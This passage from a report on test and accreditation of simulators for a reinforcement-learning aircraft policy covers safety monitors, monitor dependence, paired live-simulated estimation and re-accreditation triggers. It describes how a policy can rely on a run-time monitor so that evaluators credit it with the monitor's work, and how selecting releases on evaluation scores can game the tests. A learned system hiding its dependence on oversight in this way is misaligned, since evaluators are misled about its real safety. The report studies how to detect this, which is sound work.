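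The monitor's designers can reduce interruptions by narrowing its margins, but the monitor may then miss a real danger. False alarms are risky too. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn Auto GCAS off.

### Policies that come to depend on the monitor

If the monitor will be on the aircraft, it seems sensible to include it in training. The policy would then learn what happens after a recovery, when the aircraft is suddenly climbing away from its route. But the policy may also learn to rely on the monitor for safety.

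Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 policies to balance a simulated pendulum or dock a simulated spacecraft. They trained ten policies for each setup, from different random starting points, and tested them with the monitor on and off. These are the average docking results for one learning algorithm:

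| Task and type of monitor | Training penalty for triggering the monitor | Success, monitor on | Success, monitor off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2D, simulates the backup's path | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D, simulates the backup's path | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D, simulates the backup's path | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D, simulates the backup's path | Yes | 89% | 92% |
| 2D, uses a fixed formula | No | 85% | 83% |
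| 2D, uses a fixed formula | Yes | 88% | 89% |

The policies in the first row depended heavily on the monitor, but the pendulum policies in the same kind of test showed no dependence. Whether a docking policy became dependent varied with its random starting point, so a contractor can't assume that a retrained policy will behave like the last one.

A policy can also depend on the monitor without its success rate showing it. In the fifth row, success barely changed when the monitor was off. But the monitor, when on, intervened in an average of 242 of about 349 steps per run, and without it the policies broke a safety limit in about 155 of 230 steps. With a penalty, both counts fell to about one step per run. An accreditor should therefore count interventions and violations as well as completed missions.

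Hamilton and colleagues found that training without a monitor and penalising violations most consistently produced policies that performed well without one. A contractor can do this easily in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. They didn't test the policies on real hardware or with noisy sensors, so their results don't show how a policy performs when its monitor is wrong.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) provides some evidence for training with a monitor. Its controllers for a simulated pendulum, a cart with a pole and a quadrotor learned to choose how long to wait between commands, with longer waits counting as better. Removing the monitor and its penalty cut the average wait on the pendulum from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds, and one measure of how far the quadrotor strayed tripled. In a variant with a fixed wait, however, the monitor intervened on 80.6% of the pendulum's steps and the result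 was essentially a conventional controller, so an evaluator who checked only that the pendulum stayed upright would have credited the learned policy with the monitor's work.

The agency can check for this easily by running the frozen policy in simulation with the monitor off. The result depends on the simulator's accuracy, and the simulator may wrongly model the air near the ridges as calm. But the number of times the policy crosses the 100-metre limit doesn't depend much on how that air affects the aircraft.

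### The criteria with and without a monitor

The monitor, which enforces the 100-metre terrain limit, would change the reconnaissance aircraft's two statements of intended use as follows. All the figures are invented.

| Criterion | Without a monitor | With a monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Training:** hazards included | Every hazard on the experts' list | Every listed hazard that the monitor doesn't cover, plus the monitor, the backup and their delays |
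| **Training:** randomised settings | Ranges extend at least 25% beyond the largest measured value | Same, except for wind within 100 metres of terrain |
| **Training:** known errors | Must make a hazard more dangerous than it is | Same, except for hazards within 100 metres of terrain |
| **Training:** ten live flights | Average score at most 10 points below simulation | Same, with the monitor on and at most two interventions per flight |
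| **Training:** dependence | Not applicable | With the monitor off, the policy crosses the limit on at most one simulated flight in 20 |
| **Evaluation:** success rate | 40 live flights rule out an error of more than 15 points | Same, with the monitor on |
| **Evaluation:** clearance and timing | Average clearance error under 10 metres, radar warnings within 0.05 seconds | Same, and the simulated distance needed for a recovery is within 5 metres of the live one |
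| **Evaluation:** independence | A separate team builds the flight and wind models | Same, and that team doesn't reuse the monitor's onboard flight model |
| **Evaluation:** shared inputs | The agency varies each one and reports the effect | Same, including errors in the monitor's terrain map and position data |
| **Evaluation:** flight near ridges | Live data within 100 metres, or the run counts as unresolved | 100 live recoveries across the allowed speeds and bank angles, with none crossing the limit; any simulated run that crosses it counts as a failure |

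The contractor still keeps the same change log. The monitor justifies relaxing the training criteria only for hazards close to terrain, and the agency must collect the 100 recoveries before accepting the relaxed criteria. If commanders can lower the limit for a particular mission, as F-16 pilots can reduce Auto GCAS's safety buffers to fly low, the agency should apply the unrelaxed criteria to any flight below 100 metres.

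## Making the accreditation decision

The operational test agency sets its criteria before it sees any results, and most of the decision consists of comparing the results with those criteria. The agency sets them first because a limit is easy to move once the results are known. If the agency allows an error of 15 points in the simulated success rate and its analysts can rule out only errors above 17, someone will argue that 17 is acceptable. Department of Defense Manual 5000.102 has the agency write its accreditation plan at the beginning of the process. An agency that changes a limit later should record the date and the reason.

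### What the record contains

In Instruction 5000.61, the Department of Defense sets the minimum contents of the record and recommends the templates in a military standard, MIL-STD-3022, for writing it. Programmes that use the templates report the same things under the same headings, so an agency that inherits a simulator can quickly find what earlier users tested.

Manual 5000.102 requires more for operational testing. The simulator's manager reports on verification and validation, and the agency reports separately on accreditation, in time for the runs for record. Both reports must state the uncertainty in the results and explain how much it matters for the intended use. Reporting "plus or minus 9 points" isn't enough on its own. For example, if the department will buy the aircraft at any success rate above 60%, an error of 9 points wouldn't change the decision when the simulator's estimate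 is 85%, but could when it is 65%.

The record should describe excluded conditions in terms an analyst can check on every run, such as "winds above 10 metres per second" instead of "severe weather". The department requires protection for reports that reveal a shortfall an enemy could exploit, so outsiders may never see the most informative ones.

### Who can grant each outcome

Manual 5000.102 doesn't list the possible outcomes, but its provisions allow for four.

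| Outcome | Grounds | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full accreditation | The simulator meets every criterion across the whole intended use | Operational test agency |
| Accreditation limited to a region | It meets them in only part of the operating range | Operational test agency |
| Refusal | It fails a criterion that no narrower use avoids, or there are too few live data to judge | Operational test agency |
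| Waiver | The runs for record have to go ahead before accreditation | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, for programmes on the oversight list |

In live-fire testing, the organisations that run the tests make the accreditation decision instead of the agency. For the simulator that trained the policy, the military department would have to appoint someone to make it.

A waiver lets the runs happen on schedule, but the simulator remains unaccredited until the agency decides to accredit it. Even if the agency accredits the simulator, the Director may decide not to rely on its results.

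### Combining a few live flights with many simulated ones

Forty live flights give an imprecise success rate. Simulated missions are cheap, but averaging them with the live ones would import whatever error the simulator has. Analysts can avoid this by pairing the runs. For each live flight, they simulate the same mission, with the same route, weather and radar positions. They also simulate thousands of other missions drawn from the same mix of conditions. The control-variate estimate of the real success rate is then

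estimate = L + β × (S − P),

where L is the live success rate, P is the simulated rate on the same 40 missions, and S is the simulated rate on the large set. The weight β is the correlation between live and simulated results, multiplied by the spread of the live results and divided by the spread of the simulated ones.

Suppose the aircraft succeeds on 32 of its 40 live flights and the simulated aircraft also succeeds on 32 of those missions, with the same result on 36. In the large set it succeeds on 87%. The simulator therefore suggests that the 40 missions happened to be harder than average. The correlation and β are both about 0.69, so the estimate is

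80 + 0.69 × (87 − 80) ≈ 85%.

The formula uses only the difference between two simulated rates. If the simulator adds the same number of points to both, neither the difference nor the estimate changes. The simulator has to be right only about which missions are harder, and even if it is wrong about that, the estimate still rests on the live flights.

With unlimited simulation and a correlation of ρ, n paired flights carry as much information as n/(1 − ρ²) live flights alone:

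- ρ = 0.8: 40 ÷ (1 − 0.64) ≈ 111 flights
- ρ = 0.3: 40 ÷ (1 − 0.09) ≈ 44 flights

More simulation soon stops helping. With 4,000 extra simulated missions, the 111 is already 109.

Prediction-powered inference, in its basic form, uses the same formula with β fixed at 1. This is simpler, but it can make the estimate less precise than one from live flights alone. If live and simulated results have equal spreads, 40 live flights combined with the simulator give about the same precision as 100 live flights alone when the correlation is 0.8, but only about 29 when it is 0.3. An agency that expects a weak correlation would do better to estimate β or leave the simulator out.

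### Results on cars and robots

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the control-variate method to a self-driving car. The simulator reconstructed scenes from recorded drives, and the correlation between real and simulated results was above 0.9. With 138 paired runs at intersections and 781 simulated ones, the method estimated the average distance to the nearest vehicle as precisely as 807 real runs would have. Matching real results is unusually easy for a simulator that reconstructs the road the car drove on, so an aircraft programme shouldn't expect a sixfold gain.

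Luo and colleagues' tests of a four-legged robot show that a simulator can contribute almost nothing. Over 200 paired runs, the correlation between real and simulated errors in following speed commands was 0.07. They then used 50 of the pairs to fit a correction, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They say that matching the result without a simulator would have taken 38% more real tests, but that figure leaves out the 50 pairs used for fitting. The variance of the estimate fell by only about 6%.

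Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested a robot arm on about 120 household objects, using the β = 1 version and intervals that remain valid for small samples. At correlations of 0.72 and 0.59, they needed between a fifth and a quarter fewer real trials, whereas the ideal formula predicts reductions of about a half and a third, respectively. At a correlation of −0.05, they needed just as many real trials. They also found that control-variate intervals can be too narrow when there are few real runs, which matters to an agency with 40 flights.

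Their pairing method is worth copying. The same robot can succeed and then fail from the same starting position, so they simulated 20 slightly different starts for each real one and averaged the results.

*Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) reports a larger gain. One policy succeeded in 55% of 20 real grasps. The paired correction moved that estimate to 66%, close to the 65% from a much larger real sample. Across three sets of 20, the spread of the estimates fell from 11.5 percentage points to 2.6. But the paper's counts of paired successes and failures imply a correlation of about 0.3, which should reduce the spread by only about 5%. With only three sets, luck could explain most of the remaining reduction.

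Chen and Weng's *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026) describes an interval that stays valid no matter how bad the simulator is or how early the testers stop. A poor simulator only makes the interval wider. An agency could stop after 30 flights if the interval was already narrow enough, and save ten for a later policy. The note has only synthetic examples so far.

The correlation in the formula has to come from individual runs. *RoboWorld*'s 0.989 is a correlation across the average scores of eight policies, and using it in the formula would make 40 flights count as about 1,800. *Physical AI* cautions that this kind of agreement doesn't establish that a simulator can predict individual runs.

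### What the paired estimate leaves out

The method estimates an average, so it is little help in judging the risk of rare disasters. If no aircraft is lost in the 40 live flights, analysts have no live losses to correlate with the simulated ones. They can rule out only loss rates above about 7%, the same limit they would get without a simulator.

It also assumes that the live missions are a random sample of the conditions that matter. Testers have good reason to break this assumption by flying more often where the coverage map shows that the policy spends time but live data are missing. They then have to weight the results to match the proportions expected in service, or make a separate estimate for each region.

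Most importantly for the reconnaissance aircraft, the correction applies only to conditions like those in the live flights. Pairing simulated flights with live flights on a test range can't correct an error in how the simulation models an enemy radar that no test range has.

### Assurance cases

Criteria such as terrain clearance and radar timing cover separate parts of a simulator. An assurance case connects them to the decision through a written argument in which evidence supports smaller claims, and those support a main claim. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), by Kapusta, Jin and colleagues from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations that work for the government, proposes one for the Department of Defense. The main claim is always that the system, used within its defined scope, will do its job without unacceptable risk throughout its life. The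 programme defines the smaller claims and how stakeholders will review them, then gathers evidence and makes improvements until the stakeholders accept the case. The programme then keeps the case up to date while the system is in service.

For the aircraft, one smaller claim would be that the simulated radars detect it at realistic distances. Writing out the argument makes it clear that only intelligence estimates support this claim, while 40 live flights support the claim about terrain clearance. A reader could easily miss that difference in a table of passed criteria.

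The main objection is that the writer of a case can choose claims and evidence to fit a conclusion already reached. Kapusta and colleagues leave room for this because they have the system's developers establish the criteria and review protocols, and they don't prescribe an acceptable level of performance or risk. A contractor could build a tidy argument from the claims its simulator supports and never mention the air behind ridges. Reviewers are much better at spotting weak evidence for a stated claim than at noticing that a claim is missing.

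I think the objection succeeds against a contractor's case for its own simulator. It is weaker if the test agency writes the claims and numerical limits before it receives the evidence, and pays someone outside the programme to write the best case for refusing accreditation.

### Testing a finished model from outside

The government often receives a trained model without the data behind it, and may be unable to share its sensitive data with the developer. In response, *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) proposes treating every test, from crude simulation to live trial, as part of one "body of evidence". One of its authors worked in the Director's office.

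They want companies to share summaries of their development tests, and testers to document how realistic each test was and how the tests relate to one another. Testers would then combine results from tests with full, partial or no knowledge of the model's internals. In their example, software finds people and vehicles in drone video, and a heat map shows that most of its mistakes occur near the edges of the frame. A company could share that map without releasing any images, and testers would know to photograph trucks near the edges of the frame.

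The proposal calls for computational methods to combine the evidence but doesn't supply one. The paired estimate could combine some of it, because Luo and colleagues' version accepts several inexpensive sources at once and gives each its own weight. The agency could pair its live flights with two simulators and a small drone, though 40 flights are too few to estimate many weights reliably. The objection to assurance cases applies here too, since a company chooses what to include when it summarizes its own tests.

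### The decision on the reconnaissance aircraft

The agency has now tested the evaluation simulator with the final policy and the terrain monitor switched on. All the results are invented.

| Criterion | Result | Met? | Remaining uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 live flights rule out an error of more than 15 points in the success rate | Errors above 10 points ruled out | Yes | The interval may be too narrow for 40 flights |
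| Clearance error under 10 metres, radar warnings within 0.05 seconds, recovery distance within 5 metres | 6 metres, 0.03 seconds, 4 metres | Yes | Averages can hide larger errors in rare conditions |
| A separate team built the flight and wind models, without reusing the monitor's, and listed shared inputs | Terrain data and enemy radar estimates are shared | Yes | An error in either affects both simulators |
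| The agency varied each shared input and reported the effect | A 10% longer radar range cuts success by 14 points, and terrain errors cut it by 3 | Yes | Nobody knows the true radar range |
| 100 live recoveries, none crossing the 100-metre limit | 3 crossed, all in winds above 10 metres per second | No | How the backup performs in strong wind |

The success-rate result comes from the paired example above. The simulated rate of 87% is about 2 points above the estimate of 85%, and sampling error adds about 8 points. If the agency had used only the live flights, the gap would have been 7 points and the sampling error 10, and the simulator would have failed. The agency can use the paired method only because its accreditation plan named it before the flights. An analyst who switched to it after seeing the simulator fail would be choosing evidence to fit the conclusion.

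The failed recoveries don't rule out using the simulator in light winds, so the agency considers accrediting it for that narrower use. It limits the use by wind because analysts can set the wind at the start of a run, whereas the policy decides how close to fly to a ridge.

Narrowing the use weakens the existing evidence. The agency chose the wind cutoff of 10 metres per second after seeing which recoveries failed, so the successes below it can't confirm that the cutoff is right. An ordinary autopilot therefore flies 100 new recoveries in winds up to the cutoff, and none crosses the limit. Nine of the 40 paired flights were in stronger winds, so analysts repeat the success-rate comparison on the other 31. They can still rule out errors above about 9 percentage points.

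The agency then signs this decision:

> The agency accredits version 4.2 of the evaluation simulator for estimating mission success with policy version 17 and the terrain monitor on, in winds of up to 10 metres per second. Analysts will count any run in which the wind exceeds that limit as unresolved. They will report success against dense air defences for the shortest and longest plausible radar ranges, without combining them into one figure. Live flights have not tested the simulated enemy radars. Simulated loss rates may be used to compare routes, but not to forecast how many aircraft a unit will lose. Nobody may use this simulator to train, tune or choose a policy.

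About a fifth of the missions the agency expects in service would take place in stronger winds. The acquisition official can buy the aircraft with a wind limit in its operating rules or wait until the contractor has a backup that works in strong wind.

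## Re-accrediting when the policy, the simulator or the world changes

Two weeks after the agency signs its decision on the reconnaissance aircraft, the contractor delivers version 18 of the policy. It completes 92% of its missions in the evaluation simulator, while version 17 completed 87%. (All the aircraft's numbers here and below are invented.) The agency accredited the simulator for use with version 17 only, so it has to decide how much of its evidence still applies, which depends on what has changed.

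| Change | Evidence that survives | Evidence that lapses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained policy, same simulator | Replays of recorded flights, for states that both versions visit; recoveries that an ordinary autopilot flew | The paired success rates, which belong to the old policy |
| Updated simulator, same policy | All live flights, unless engineers used them to make the update | All simulated results |
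| New threat, sensor or environment | Results for parts the change doesn't affect | Live and simulated results for the parts it does affect |

A simulator update is often the easiest change to check. The aircraft hasn't changed, so analysts can keep the 40 live flights and rerun only the simulated half of each pair, which takes less than a day. The rerun is still necessary because an update that makes a simulator more accurate in general can make it less accurate for a particular policy.

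A change in the world is the easiest to miss because it can happen without a new version of the policy or the simulator. The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for static targets such as buildings. Crews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. Similarly, a unit might start flying the reconnaissance aircraft where an enemy jams satellite navigation, using the same software version that the agency tested.

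### Why an unchanged simulator can stop being good enough

Suppose version 18 has learned to hide from radar in narrow valleys. The simulator overstates success by 1 percentage point on missions that avoid these valleys and by 25 points on missions that enter them, because its wind model doesn't funnel air between the hillsides. Version 17 entered a valley on 4% of its missions, so the simulator overstated its success by

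0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 25 ≈ 2 points.

Version 18 enters one on 60% of its missions, so the figure becomes

0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 25 = 15.4 points.

The evaluation statement allows an error of 15 points, so the simulator was adequate for version 17 but is inadequate for version 18, although its code has not changed. The real success rate fell from about 85% to about 77%, while the simulated rate rose by 5 points.

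The agency could avoid this by collecting a full set of evidence for every release. With a release every two weeks and 40 paired live flights for each, that would take 1,040 flights a year. At the earlier price of $150,000 a flight, they would cost $156 million, nearly four times the contractor's $40 million bid for the aircraft. The programme therefore has to decide in advance which changes require new evidence.

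### A set of triggers

The agency could run the first four of these checks on every release and let the last one run on the calendar.

| Check | Trigger for new evidence | If the trigger is too strict | If it is too loose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 fixed simulated missions (regression scenarios) | Success falls by more than 2 points | Chance flags sound releases | The fleet loses abilities it had |
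| Shift in visited states since version 17 | More than 10%, or more than 2% of flight time in states without live data | Every useful new tactic costs live flights | The policy flies where nobody has checked the simulator |
| Perception tolerances, measured again on the new detector | A renderer error above 80% of its tolerance | The contractor perfects details that don't matter | Renderer faults pass for detector faults |
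| Five standing live flights | Any crossing of the 100-metre limit, or three failed missions | Bad luck delays good releases | Five successes reassure people too easily |
| Expiry date | 12 months after the decision | Analysts repeat work for nothing | The threat data go stale |

**Regression scenarios.** If versions 17 and 18 get different results on about 100 of the 1,000 missions, the net change has a standard error of about 1 point. With a 2-point trigger, a release that is no worse than version 17 has about a 2% chance of causing a false alarm, which amounts to less than one a year. But a release that is 2 points worse would pass half the time. A 1-point trigger would miss only 16% of those releases but cause about four false alarms a year. Simulated missions take few resources to run, so the agency can run 4,000 instead and halve the standard error.

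More missions don't correct the simulator's own mistakes, though. Version 18 would pass this check easily, because its simulated score went up.

Fortnightly scoring could also lead the contractor to select policies by their results in the evaluation simulator. The agency can limit this by keeping the missions secret and telling the contractor only whether a release passed.

**Visited states.** Analysts already have a map of where version 17 spends its time. They make the same map for the new version and compute

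D = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of time that the old and new versions spend in region i. D runs from 0, when the two maps are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap at all. Suppose version 17 spent 45% of its time over open ground, 54% beside hillsides and 1% in narrow valleys, and version 18 spends 40%, 35% and 25%. Then D is half of 5 + 19 + 24, or 24%.

The formula can also help choose the threshold. When a policy's visited states shift by D, the simulator's average error can grow by at most D times the difference between its largest and smallest regional errors. If the one-step error is 10% in valleys and 1% elsewhere, version 17's average error is 1.09%. If an agency allows an average of 2%, the error can grow by 0.91 points. Dividing that by the 9-point difference between regions gives a threshold of about 10%.

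This works only where analysts know the errors. In a valley without live data they can only guess at them, so the agency needs the separate trigger for time in unmeasured states. That trigger's 2% limit allows 24 seconds in such states during a 20-minute mission, so analysts should still check any new region for hazards.

Two batches of missions with the same policy never give identical maps, and the random differences add up as analysts divide the states more finely. Analysts should therefore first measure D between two batches of version 17 and set the threshold well above that figure. They should also compare each release with version 17, not with the release before it. Otherwise, ten successive releases that each move 8% from the last could end up 80% away from version 17 without ever reaching a 10% threshold.

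Testers can renew the perception tolerances with the saved degraded images. The 80% margin is there because the tolerances come from a sample of images, so a renderer exactly at a limit would pass or fail by chance.

**Standing flights.** Three of the five flights could repeat the same routes for every release, and the other two could test conditions that the new policy encounters but that have no live data. Five mission results are too few to show reliably whether the policy has got worse. If two failures in five were the trigger, a policy that still succeeds 85% of the time would set it off in 16% of releases, and one that had fallen to 77% in only about a third. With a trigger of three failures, the figures are about 3% and 8%. The flights are more useful for checking clearance from terrain and the timing of radar warnings, which testers can measure continuously and compare with the simulator's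 predictions.

An accreditation should have an expiry date because the other checks detect only changes that somebody measures, and an enemy can change a radar's software secretly. When the accreditation expires, analysts should check whether the intelligence estimates, terrain data and operating conditions are still right, and request new flights only where they are not. A single date for every input would be crude because terrain changes more slowly than radars, so the agency could set a separate date for each.

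Five standing flights for each of the 26 releases, plus the other 35 for each of the four releases a year that set off a trigger, would come to 130 + 140 = 270 flights, about a quarter of the original figure. When a release sets off a trigger, the unit can keep flying version 17 in the meantime. It can't do this if the world has changed, because version 17 is then out of date too.

### What the rules say about updates

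The Department of Defense requires most parts of such a scheme in Manual 5000.101, but leaves each programme to set the numbers. The programme manager must write a post-fielding plan with the criteria that will trigger further operational testing. Test plans must state when and how often developers train the models, including during test events, and identify the regression testing and validation that each round of training requires. The test strategy must include a plan to monitor changes in the design or environment. Test organisations must also enable "timely detection of data drift", meaning a change in the inputs the system receives, and support ways to revert to an earlier version.

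The manual excludes reinforcement learning, so these requirements apply to the programme's detector but not to its manoeuvre policy. The omission matters more for updates than for the first release. A detector's inputs usually drift because of outside changes, which monitoring can detect, but a retrained policy changes its own inputs, and the manual has no equivalent of the visited-state check.

In its September 2025 guidebook's section on continuous testing, the Department of Defense recommends replacing separate, consecutive test phases with one process that runs through development and service. A single team tests early and often, automates what it can, breaks the system into modules and monitors the deployed aircraft in real time. The department acknowledges that contracts may not pay for continuous testing, that it is harder to sustain for larger systems, and that "current policy does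 not always support" it. It also concedes that hoping to combine contractor, developmental and operational testing with operator training may be optimistic. A single team would be hard to reconcile with the independence that the department recommends elsewhere in the guidebook, so the agency should at least keep its own scenarios and simulator.

The guidebook also suggests code isolation, which would cut the number of releases that need checking. Developers keep safety-critical software separate, so changes to other software need only limited tests. A new map display, for example, wouldn't require live flights. But nobody can isolate the part of a neural network that handles valleys, so any retraining counts as a change to the whole policy.

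Some systems keep learning while they operate. The department warns that a test result for such a system describes it only at the time of the test. The system could later drift from the performance that testers measured, or forget rare situations that matter. Checks tied to releases would never start, because there would be no release. The aircraft's learned components are frozen, and the agency has good reason to insist that they stay frozen.

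The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has also paid for research on the problem. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) describes the first year of work by the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, a group of universities. Part of that work dealt with testing weapons "built to change over time". The researchers developed recommendations for evaluating learning systems in use, and Bayesian methods that combine contractor, developmental, simulated and operational results. The report covers foundations, with case studies on real programmes planned for the following year, so it doesn't offer a threshold an agency could adopt.

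The Bayesian idea is still useful here. In one common version, analysts count each old flight as a fraction of a new one. Version 17 succeeded on 32 of its 40 flights. Suppose version 18 succeeds on two of its five. If old flights count in full, the estimate for version 18 is 34 out of 45, or 76%. If they count for a tenth, it is 5.2 out of 9, or 58%. Because the estimate depends heavily on the fraction, the agency should set a rule for choosing it before version 18 flies. A sensible rule would lower the fraction as D rises.

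### The software acquisition pathway in 2026

The aircraft's releases would probably come through the software acquisition pathway, the department's process for buying software in frequent increments. O'Hearn, Smith and Creel (2026) explain in *Transforming Acquisition for Speed, Agility, and Effectiveness* that a programme on this pathway must show that its software is viable for operational use within a year of first committing development money. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth made this the preferred pathway for the software in all business and weapon programmes. According to Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition*, a programme can combine the software pathway with another pathway for the hardware. An airframe could therefore pass a few large reviews over several years while its policy changed every fortnight.

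The underlying instruction, 5000.87, dates from October 2020, and Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* listed no revision of it as of June 2026. The parent instruction, which covers all the pathways, changed in April 2026.

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, applied the pathway's planning documents to two imaginary programmes, a targeting system that uses AI and an ordinary flight planner. They found the guidance good enough for updating the flight planner. For the targeting system, it explicitly supported testing but gave no clear triggers for detecting drift, retraining or re-authorising the system. They warn that a programme may treat a material change to a model as an ordinary software update, which is how version 18 would reach a unit.

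Their evidence is limited because one analyst made all the judgments and the study stops at the planning phase. Their list of governing documents also omits Manual 5000.101, which requires programmes to write trigger criteria, so the gap is somewhat narrower than they report, though still wide for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Lugo and Davis also note that the pathway doesn't clearly require a record linking each release to its data, training configuration and model weights. Without that record, the agency can't tell whether a release changed the map display or the policy.

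Programmes also need staff to act on the triggers. O'Hearn, Smith and Creel expect them to struggle to find people who can collect data and retrain models in time, especially when the data are classified.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for medical devices that learn. A company that sells software for finding tumours in scans, for example, can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the modifications the company expects to make and how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release a retrained version that follows it without applying again, provided the changes stay within the device's intended use. Congress wrote this arrangement into law in 2022.

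The basic arrangement would carry over well. The contractor and the agency would agree on the permitted changes, the tests and the pass marks before anyone had a new version to defend. The aircraft's training statement already allows this on a small scale by letting the contractor change the simulator within approved ranges. The limit to the intended use would also carry over, so a new enemy radar or a new camera would fall outside the plan and the programme would have to go back to the agency.

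The aircraft's detector fits the FDA's model much better than its manoeuvre policy does. Tumour-detection software doesn't choose which patients to scan, so its maker can learn a good deal by testing every version on the same held-back images. The same is true of the aircraft's detector, provided the images are real. A retrained manoeuvre policy flies to different places, so a fixed test set can miss what has changed. The plan for the policy therefore has to limit where it flies as well as set a minimum score.

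Medical companies can also collect scans with known diagnoses, but the agency can't collect flights against an enemy's newest radar. Hospitals and patients change, but they don't study the software to defeat it. An enemy that learns the aircraft's habits may make a policy less effective even if the programme changes nothing, which is a reason for a shorter expiry date than a medical device would need.

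The FDA also has the force of law over the companies it regulates. The test agency would need the contract to oblige the contractor to follow the plan and hand over its release records. It could then add a clause like this to its decision:

> This accreditation also covers any later policy version that the contractor trains within the approved ranges and that passes the four release checks against version 17. If a version fails a check, analysts may not use the simulator to estimate its success until the agency reviews new live flights. The accreditation does not cover a new sensor, a change to the terrain monitor, or an enemy radar outside the range analysts have already tried. It expires after 12 months.

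Under this clause, version 18 would pass the regression scenarios but fail on visited states, so the agency would send its next live flights to the valleys.
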